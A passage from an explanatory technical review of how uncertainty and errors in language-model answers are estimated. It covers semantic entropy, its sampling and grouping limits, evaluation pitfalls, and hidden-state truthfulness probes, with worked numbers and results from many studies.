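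To find out why, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question in the same dataset that led to a different answer. The model switched to the answer implied by the borrowed reasoning in at least 92% of cases, and again gave it a probability close to 1. So the answer token mostly restates the conclusion of the reasoning before it. Yaldiz and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by adding a training penalty that pushes the answer token towards even odds whenever the model is wrong. On CommonsenseQA, this cut the smallest model's ECE from 0.244 to 0.160 with no loss of accuracy.

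Müller and colleagues found well-spread probabilities in a Qwen3 reasoning model. Their model was a later version with 30 billion parameters, and they used different tests, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But the results do show that a finding about one model may not hold for another, even in the same family.

A little probability theory shows where the missing doubt has gone. The chance that a model gives a particular answer is an average over all the chains of reasoning r that it might have written:

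P(answer | question) = Σ_r P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

The final token's probability is conditional on the one chain of reasoning that the model happened to write. Suppose that 70% of chains lead to Canberra and 30% to Sydney, and that the model gives the final answer a probability of about 0.99 in each. The model's overall probability of answering Canberra is then about 0.70, but this figure can't be read from the token probabilities of any single response. Estimating it requires sampling several responses and grouping those that give the same answer.

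## Semantic entropy: uncertainty about meaning

Semantic entropy measures how spread out a model's sampled answers are over different meanings. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023. Most later work uses the version from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024).

Semantic entropy is designed to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave the wrong one, G12D. The definition excludes systematic reasoning errors and misconceptions learned from training data.

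### From samples to a score

Farquhar and colleagues first sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1, plus one at a temperature of 0.1 to represent the answer a user would see.

The second step is to group the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. "It's Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" pass this test. "It's Canberra" and "It's an inland city" fail, because the entailment runs only one way. The software takes the answers one at a time and uses another language model to compare each with the first member of every existing group. If none matches, the answer starts a new group. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare sentences, since its judgements agreed well with human raters', and DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained to recognise entailment, for longer texts.

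The third step adds up the probability of all the answers s in each group c and takes the entropy over the groups:

P(c | question) = Σ_(s in c) P(s | question)

SE = −Σ_c P(c | question) × log P(c | question)

A model can produce far too many different answers to add them all up, so the samples have to stand in for them. Suppose six of the ten name Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. Using the shares as probabilities, the entropy is

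−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers give 0, even if all ten are wrong.

Grouping answers by meaning also reverses the earlier comparison, in which the treaty date looked safer than the capital of Australia. If Sydney has all the remaining probability after Canberra, the entropy is 0.61 nats for the capital and 1.05 nats for the year of the treaty.

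The score describes the question rather than a particular answer, so with the 6–3–1 split it is 0.90 whether the user sees "Canberra" or "Melbourne". Like first-token confidence, it isn't a probability of being right until someone calibrates it on labelled answers. The share of samples that agree with the displayed answer, 0.6 for Canberra, is closer to a confidence in that answer. Researchers have mostly tested semantic entropy for discrimination rather than calibration.

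### Results on short answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested six post-trained open-weight models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models gave one-sentence answers to questions from five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, and stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The average was 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's last hidden state.

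Semantic entropy's lead over other methods looks smaller on newer models. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared it with several alternatives on five similar datasets, again with ten samples. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Entropy without grouping | P(True) | Structural version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
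| Qwen3 4B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

P(True), which had trailed by nine points in 2024, was ahead on three of the four models. The last column shows Zhao and colleagues' own method, structural semantic entropy. Ordinary semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different, while the structural version allows degrees of similarity. It links every pair of answers in a graph, weighting each link by the probability that one answer entails the other plus half the probability that the two are neutral. It then searches for the nested clusters that most compactly describe a random walk on the graph, and the entropy that remains is the score. Answers that fall into a few related families therefore count as less uncertain than the same number of unrelated answers. Zhao and colleagues prove that ordinary semantic entropy is the special case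 with a single level of clusters.

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) ranked eleven uncertainty scores by how well they flagged wrong answers from five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Entropy over exact wordings ranked third or fourth, while the original semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh. This is hard to reconcile with the founding result, because semantic entropy was supposed to do better by ignoring paraphrases. Villani and colleagues likewise found that plain perplexity did slightly better than semantic entropy on Llama 3 8B. Semantic entropy clearly helps predict errors, but these results make it hard to argue that it reliably beats scores that take less compute when answers are short.

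### Meanings that ten samples miss

Ten samples will often miss the rarer meanings, which makes the model look more certain than it is. If each meaning's probability is proportional to one over its rank, ten samples will miss at least one meaning on average when there are five or more.

McCabe and colleagues borrowed a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has failed to find. The clue is the number of species seen exactly once, f₁. If n is the number of samples, the estimated coverage is

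C = 1 − f₁/n

In the 6–3–1 example only Melbourne appears once, so C is 0.9. A standard correction then shrinks every share p_i by C and divides each term by the chance that n samples would include that meaning at all:

H = −Σ_i C p_i log(C p_i) / (1 − (1 − C p_i)^n)

This raises the entropy in the example from 0.90 to 1.06 nats. McCabe and colleagues also estimate the number of meanings from the entailment model's probabilities, and use the larger of the two estimates.

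They tested the correction by treating semantic entropy from 100 samples as the true value and estimating it from ten. The mean squared error fell from 0.68 to 0.45 for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and from 2.04 to 0.73 for Mistral 7B on biomedical questions. The corrected version had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and rose to fourth or fifth in the ranking of error detectors. The estimated number of meanings alone did even better, ranking in the top four.

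More samples would also help, but they require more computation. Zhao and colleagues found that gains on short answers began to level off at about five samples, though ten still helped. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a Bayesian estimator to reduce the computation needed.

### Long answers

Two accurate biographies of the same person rarely have the same meaning as a whole. Resampling them sentence by sentence doesn't help much, because the next sentence may be about family in one sample and work in another even when the model is uncertain only about the order of the facts.

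Farquhar and colleagues worked around this in five steps:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The original model answers each question three more times, in as few words as possible.
4. The software computes semantic entropy over those three answers and the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

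They tried this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who were notable enough for a Wikipedia page but had little else written about them online. Of the 150 claims, 45 were false. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only when the system could discard more than a fifth of the claims, starting with the most suspicious. The procedure takes a lot of computation because it needs 18 extra answers per claim. The main source of errors was the second step, where the questions often missed the point of the claim.

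Later versions skip the questions and compare each claim directly with complete resampled answers. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), for example, an entailment model labels each of 25 resamples as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither, and the score is the entropy over those three labels. Oddly, the entropy is zero if all 25 resamples contradict the claim, just as it is if all 25 support it.

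Zhao and colleagues also reuse whole answers, and give low uncertainty to claims that many of the ten resamples support. They tested 7,407 claims about people and other subjects of Wikipedia articles, written by DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, and Gemini 3 Flash, a closed one. About a quarter of the claims were false. A counting version of semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.85, compared with 0.81 to 0.86 for the structural version and 0.52 to 0.68 for stated confidence. The semantic entropy results are among the best for any version of the method, and neither version required token probabilities or hidden states.

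### What the weights add

The full version of semantic entropy weights each sampled answer by its probability. Farquhar and colleagues use the length-normalised probability, which is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and rescale the group totals to sum to one. Suppose this mean is 0.8 for each Canberra answer, 0.6 for each Sydney answer and 0.2 for the Melbourne answer. The group totals are 4.8, 1.8 and 0.2, which give shares of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. The entropy is then 0.70 nats, compared with 0.90 without weighting.

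The discrete version only counts the answers in each group, so it works on any model that returns text. Farquhar and colleagues used it for GPT-4, whose API did not then return token probabilities. On the open-weight models, they found that it did about as well as the full version. McCabe and colleagues compared the group probabilities from the two versions and found them nearly identical, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) almost always well below 0.01. Grey-box access therefore adds very little to this method. Token probabilities mattered mainly when a very rare meaning was sampled by chance, as Melbourne is in the example.

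Users of open and closed models get the same information from these samples, but their costs differ. Ten extra answers mean about eleven times as much generation, and sorting them can take up to 90 entailment judgements if no two agree. Someone who runs the model can process the question once for all ten samples, set any temperature and pay only for the computing time, whereas a user of a closed model pays its maker's price for each sample.

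Hidden states do allow something that text doesn't, which is estimating semantic entropy without sampling. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a linear classifier for this. For each training question they saved the hidden state h from one layer at one token, drew ten samples and computed discrete semantic entropy. They split the questions into high and low entropy at the threshold that left the least variation within the two halves, then fitted a logistic regression:

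P(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The probe learns only the weights w and the constant b. Training needs no answer key because the labels come from the model's own samples. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the model for each new question. It can even read the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.95. Some of that performance may come from shortcuts. On the biomedical dataset, which includes many yes-or-no questions, a probe could do well just by detecting the question type. In a more convincing experiment, Kossen and colleagues added passages containing the answers to trivia questions. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, though it had not been trained on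 questions with passages.

The probes detected wrong answers as well as classifiers trained directly on correctness when both were tested on the kinds of question they were trained on. On new kinds of question, the probes did better by 2.2 to 10.5 AUROC points, depending on the model. They did worse than semantic entropy computed from samples.

In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a distribution over the meanings of a model's answers rather than only a single number. They sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 training questions and turned each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. A small student network, with 600,000 to 10 million parameters, learned to predict the distribution of those vectors from the hidden state at the end of the question. The entropy of the predicted distribution is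 the uncertainty score. The table gives average AUROCs over seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on an open-ended version of the exam benchmark MMLU.

| Method | Samples needed per new question | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Semantic entropy probe | None | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Spread of answer embeddings (the teacher) | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |
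| Student network | None | 0.708 | 0.623 |

The student does about as well as its teacher, but the teacher is weak. For most of the models, the predicted distribution distinguished the model's own answer from an answer to some other question with an AUROC above 0.95. It was poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.62. The older probe is the better choice for error detection. It loses four or five points of AUROC on trivia but saves a lot of computation, and it requires access to the hidden states.

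### Errors that never vary

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, semantic entropy is zero, just as it is when the model consistently gives the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't meant to detect such errors. Their AUROCs still count every kind of error, so they regard those figures as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also take the good results as evidence that confabulations made up a large part of the errors in their tests.

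*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy separately on inconsistent errors and on self-consistent errors, where 15 samples all meant the same as the model's main answer. Across four models and two datasets, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, often worse than guessing. This drop follows almost from the definition, because semantic entropy measures variation in meaning and the self-consistent errors were chosen for having none. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers do vary in meaning and so get higher entropy than the errors.

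Their count of such errors, across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, is more informative. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 40 errors in 100 answers and a large one makes 15, with 10 self-consistent errors for each. Sampling could then expose at most 30 of the small model's 40 errors and 5 of the large model's 15. The temperature of 0.5 probably inflated the number of self-consistent errors, because it makes samples more alike than the usual 1 does. Semantic entropy also doesn't always do worse on larger models. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it did much better on the 70-billion-parameter Llama than on the 8-billion one. But if the trend in error counts continues, sampling will catch a shrinking share of the strongest models' errors.

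Different models seldom make the same consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Asking a second model is therefore a plausible remedy, and Tan and colleagues got better results by adding a classifier trained on a second model's hidden states.

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then added a preamble to the same questions, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases in which the answer became wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these errors counted as certain under the threshold that best separated certain from uncertain answers, whether certainty was measured by token probability or by semantic entropy.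 The confident errors also recurred across preambles more often than chance would predict. For Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap between the confident errors under two different preambles was 17%, against 3% for random sets of errors of the same size.

Simhi and colleagues chose their preambles to produce errors, so the 10% to 40% range is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. The models answered correctly without the preamble, so sampling across several wordings of the question, as well as random seeds, should expose some of these errors. Farquhar and colleagues had proposed rephrasing as an extension of their method.

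### Several right answers, and faulty grouping

Semantic entropy can also be high because a question has many right answers. "Name a continent" has seven, and a model that chose among them evenly would have a semantic entropy of 1.95 nats without ever being wrong. McCabe and colleagues built a set of 131 questions like this. The most extreme, naming a piece by Beethoven, has 722 acceptable answers. Requests for advice often have several good answers too, such as different exercises for a stiff back or different lawful ways to structure a sale. Splitting an answer into claims should help, because a question about a single claim, such as "Is this exercise safe after surgery?", has fewer right answers than "What should I do?"

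Mistakes in grouping can raise or lower the score. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes gave 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The entailment model treated these as different meanings, so the method flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. An even split between the two would give an entropy of 0.69 nats. Grouping answers that differ in meaning is more dangerous. If the entailment model missed the difference between G12C and G12D, or between 5 and 50 milligrams, the score would be low even though the language model was guessing.

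McCabe and colleagues checked by hand how GPT-4o-mini's answers to their 131 questions were grouped. When the answers to a question had several meanings, a small entailment model agreed with the human annotator on about 85% of pairs. When all the answers meant the same thing, it agreed on 89%, wrongly separating the other 11%. GPT-4o-mini did no better overall as the judge, agreeing on 84% and 80% respectively. Wrongly splitting groups raises the estimated entropy, while taking too few samples lowers it. These errors can partly cancel out, but not reliably for any particular question.

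### How the grading of answers changes the scores

Calculating an AUROC for error detection requires labeling each answer as right or wrong, and researchers usually do this with software. Many have used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer and can mark a correct but wordy answer as wrong. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that both the grading and the uncertainty scores can depend on the length of the answer. If a grader marks long answers down and a detector gives them high uncertainty, the detector will seem to find errors when it is measuring length.

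Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, work out the effect of bad grading. If the grader flips each verdict at random with probability p, the measured AUROC becomes

AUROC_noisy = AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If one in ten of the grader's verdicts is flipped at random, a method with a true score of 0.79 appears to score 0.73. Random flips pull all methods towards 0.5 in the same way and preserve their ranking. Systematic mistakes can change the ranking, so a researcher can make a favoured method look good by choosing a convenient grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues deliberately chose graders to favour each of 14 methods, and counted how often each method reached the top three. This raised perplexity from 12.5% of cases to 44%, the lowest token probability in the answer from 12.5% to 50%, and the length of the answer,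 used by itself as an uncertainty score, from 31% to 56%.

Semantic entropy did better than most other methods in these re-examinations. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced ROUGE with a language-model judge, which agreed more closely with human graders. On one dataset, this change lowered the score of a method called Eigenscore by 19% for a Llama model and 30% for a Mistral model, while semantic entropy's score changed only modestly. Farquhar and colleagues did not rely on ROUGE for their main results. They used GPT-4 to grade the sentence-length answers and checked its grades against human ones. When Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged over several judges, length-normalised semantic entropy ranked in the top three in 56% of cases, more often than any other method. Choosing a grader that favoured it could raise that figure only to 67%.

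That defence applies only to the length-normalised version. Without length normalisation, semantic entropy reached the top three in 12.5% of cases, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that the normalisation has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

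## Truthfulness probes: reading correctness from hidden states

A truthfulness probe is a classifier trained on hidden states. It might flag an error that a model makes every time, which semantic entropy can't do, and it can score a single answer with almost no extra computation.

### Building a probe

A researcher starts with hundreds or thousands of statements whose truth is not in doubt, runs each one through the model, and saves the hidden state h at one layer and one token. The model itself doesn't change. Logistic regression then finds the weights w and constant b that best predict the labels:

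p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Kossen and colleagues used the same formula to predict semantic entropy. Only the labels differ.

The researcher has to choose which layer and token to take the hidden state from. The first layers deal mostly with individual words and the last ones with choosing the next token, so the best layer usually lies in between. Researchers usually try several and keep the one that works best on validation examples. To find the right token, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran Llama 2 13B on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and then on "The city of Chicago is in Canada". During the second run they replaced one hidden state at a time with the matching one from the first, and measured how far each swap moved the model towards calling the statement true. Swaps on the statement's last word and full stop had a large effect at some layers, so Marks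 and Tegmark took their hidden states from the full stop.

Suppose each hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands, and a researcher had saved the hidden states for four true and four false statements. The last two columns give the scores from two kinds of probe, where a positive score means the probe predicts "true".

| Label | Hidden state | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
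| True | (6, 4) | 10.5 | 5 |
| True | (5, 5) | 7.5 | 1 |
| True | (3, 1) | 1.5 | 5 |
| True | (2, 2) | −1.5 | 1 |
| False | (3, 4) | 1.5 | −1 |
| False | (2, 5) | −1.5 | −5 |
| False | (0, 1) | −7.5 | −1 |
| False | (−1, 2) | −10.5 | −5 |

The difference of means needs no training. The true statements average (4, 3) and the false ones (1, 3), so the direction from false to true is

θ = μ_true − μ_false = (3, 0)

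The score is θ·(h − m), where m = (2.5, 3) is the midpoint between the two averages. It classifies six of the eight statements correctly. It misses two because both numbers also rise and fall together with something unrelated to truth, such as the length of the statement, which pushes a true statement down to 2 and a false one up to 3.

Logistic regression learns to cancel that disturbance by subtracting the second number from the first. Because the two classes separate perfectly, its weights would grow without limit, so researchers add a penalty on large weights. If training stops at w = (2, −2) and b = 1, all eight statements fall on the correct side of the boundary, and (2, 2) gets a probability of 0.73.

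Logistic regression classifies better in this example, but truth changes only the first number, and the difference of means points exactly in that direction. Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of means for this reason. They found that adding it to hidden states usually changed a model's true/false answers more than adding the logistic-regression direction did. For classification, they correct θ by multiplying it by the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix of the states around their class averages. In the example, Σ⁻¹θ points along (5, −4) and classifies all eight correctly.

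### Finding a direction without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, replaced the labels with the logical rule that the answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Do antibiotics cure the common cold? Yes" and the same question followed by "No", and computes a hidden state for each.

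The most obvious difference between the two states is the last word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimises the average over all pairs of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. With this term alone, the probe could output 0.5 for everything with zero loss, so the second term rewards confidence. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A pair at 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and a contradictory pair at 0.9 and 0.9 has a loss of 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. For a new question, the probability of "yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 for the first pair.

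The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which slightly inflates the results, though in practice a few labelled questions would be enough to identify the "true" end. Across five models, including T5 and GPT-J, and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias toward one option, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels.

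"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tests whether prompts that begin with wrongly answered questions mislead the models. These prompts had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model didn't fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after), so the hidden states still held information about the correct answers that the model's outputs no longer reflected.

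The drawback is that any feature with opposite values in the two texts satisfies the rule, even one unrelated to truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that once the yes/no difference is removed, the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge. The labels used in ordinary probing rule out many of these unrelated features, and in these tests they raised accuracy by another 12.5 points.

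### True statements and right answers

A probe's training labels determine what it predicts. A probe trained on statements labeled true or false estimates whether a given sentence is true, whoever wrote it, while one trained on the model's own answers, labeled right or wrong, estimates whether the model's answer to a question is correct.

Early work mostly tested whether hidden states could be used to tell true statements from false ones. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network on the hidden states for five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer they tried, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, did little better than guessing.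 The probability OPT assigned to a sentence was also a poor guide to its truth. It gave "The Earth is flat" a probability nearly 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", presumably because people write the first sentence more often. The classifier scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62.

Marks and Tegmark tested more carefully whether a probe merely detects plausible text. They included negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in France", because Llama 2 70B tended to give false sentences of this kind a higher probability than true ones. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary in the two larger Llama 2 models. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets.

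Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that language models learn to represent truth because it helps them predict text. In their account, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so a model that separates the two can predict the next words better. They reproduced the effect in a one-layer model, which first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false.

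### Probing the model's own answers

A person who wants advice mainly cares about the second kind of probe. To build one, a researcher asks the model thousands of questions with known answers, lets it reply freely, grades the replies, and trains the probe to predict the grades from the model's hidden states.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested truthfulness probes on pretrained and post-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using ten datasets. They took the hidden state from the exact answer, the words that determine whether the reply is correct, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier researchers had usually taken it from the last token of the question or of the reply. Orgad and colleagues used a language model to locate the exact answer. The table gives AUROCs for the post-trained models.

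| Method | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, maths | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| P(True) for the exact answer | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

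The choice of token made a large difference for Mistral and a small one for Llama on trivia. The probe at the end of the question scored around 0.75 before the model had written a word, so it can only have been estimating whether the model tends to get the question right. Orgad and colleagues trained and tested these probes on the same kind of task, and the advantage over token probabilities mostly disappeared when they tested the probes on different tasks.

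They also sampled 30 replies to each trivia question and trained further probes to recognise patterns of error. The probes were good at recognising questions that produced many different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at recognising those on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). Probes can therefore detect some of the errors that semantic entropy misses, but not reliably. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* When a model recalls wrong information about a subject the way it would recall a fact, its hidden states largely overlap with those of correct answers, and standard detectors fail.

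### From a score to a confidence

A probe's output lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't necessarily the probability that a statement is true. When Azaria and Mitchell applied their classifier to 245 sentences that OPT had written, it classified about 70% of them as true, though only 49% were. They then used some of the sentences to choose a new threshold. For the best layer, the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.88, and accuracy rose from 64% to 71%.

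A threshold only gives a verdict. To get a calibrated confidence, a researcher can take the probe's raw score s = w·h + b and fit two numbers, a and c, on questions that the probe has not seen:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + c)))

Suppose a probe has overfitted its training questions and its confidences are too extreme, so that the best fit is a = 0.5 and c = −0.2. A confidence of 0.95 then becomes 0.78. The AUROC stays the same as long as a is positive. The held-out set needs new questions, not just new answers to the old ones, because the probe may have learned which of the old questions were hard.

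Logistic regression probes sometimes need little calibration correction. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on new questions from TriviaQA and three other factual datasets. Their models write out a chain of reasoning before answering, and the probe uses the hidden state just before the final answer. The table gives the ECE for Qwen3-14B.

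| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| Natural Questions | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe also had the better AUROC and Brier score on every dataset, both for Qwen and for an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model. On EntityQuestions, for example, Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91. The SimpleQA result is less impressive than it looks, because giving every answer a confidence of 0.07 would be perfectly calibrated there, and Ministral's probe had an AUROC of only 0.63. Even so, the probe does much better than the probability of the answer token after a chain of reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues found that this probability was close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong.

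The gain is smaller in forecasting. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports an ECE of 0.044 for a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. When the model stated a probability of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time.

Much of what these probes detect is the difficulty of the question. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, AUROC fell to about 0.65. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) predicted one model's correctness from another model's hidden states, using Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The other model's states mostly worked about as well as the model's own, probably because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions. When only one of the two models was right, a model's own hidden states had an advantage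 of about 5% on factual questions and none in maths.

Long solutions are also wrong more often, and *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) warns that a probe can do well by detecting the length and format of an answer or the difficulty of the problem. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states from early in the reasoning added little across questions once difficulty was taken into account, but they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A good estimate of difficulty is useful to a reader deciding which answers to check, but it may not require access to the answering model's weights.

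### Invented names and facts in long answers

A long answer needs more than one score because it can contain one invented citation among twenty real ones. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. The probes look for invented entities, such as people, dates, places and citations, because entities have clear boundaries in the text and can often be checked with a search engine.

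They had the models write long answers to prompts about specialised topics, famous people, scientific references and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, then marked each entity in the answers as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Entities with either of the last two labels counted as invented. Every token in an entity was given that entity's label.

The probe is again a logistic regression, this time on a layer near the end of the model. Its training has to deal with the fact that only part of an entity may be wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the "02". The loss therefore has two parts:

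L = (1 − ω) Σ_i w_i BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max_(i in s) p_i)

BCE is the cross-entropy between a yes-or-no label y and a probability p. The first part scores each token i, and w_i makes tokens inside entities count ten times as much as the rest. The second part scores each entity s by the token where the probe rates an error most likely. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first learns from every token and then concentrates on the highest-rated token in each entity.

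Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's layers. The table compares AUROCs for two Llama models. Neither probe's training data included health questions.

| Method | Long factual answers, 8B | Long factual answers, 70B | Long health answers, 8B | Long health answers, 70B | TriviaQA, 8B | TriviaQA, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
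| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The advantage is largest on long answers, where token probabilities and semantic entropy perform worst. On trivia, the 8B model's token entropy reached 0.94 and beat the linear probe. Probes trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers, so the expensive labels seem necessary. The LoRA version also changes the model it monitors, though a penalty on output differences kept that change very small with little loss in detection performance. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports further gains from replacing the linear probe with a small neural network.

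A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the real entities, the best probe catches about 70% of the invented ones. In an answer with 40 real names and dates and 10 invented ones, it would flag 4 of the real ones and miss 3 of the invented ones. Obeso and colleagues also tested deferral on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, by replacing the answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. Accuracy on the remaining answers rose, but reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones. They consider this too unreliable for practical use.

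The method also isn't designed to detect false claims about real things, such as "Antibiotics cure the common cold", which contains no invented entity. A lot of bad advice consists of errors like this. The probes did detect wrong solutions to maths problems, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.88, so they apparently respond to more than invented names.

### Why a probe can beat the model's own answer

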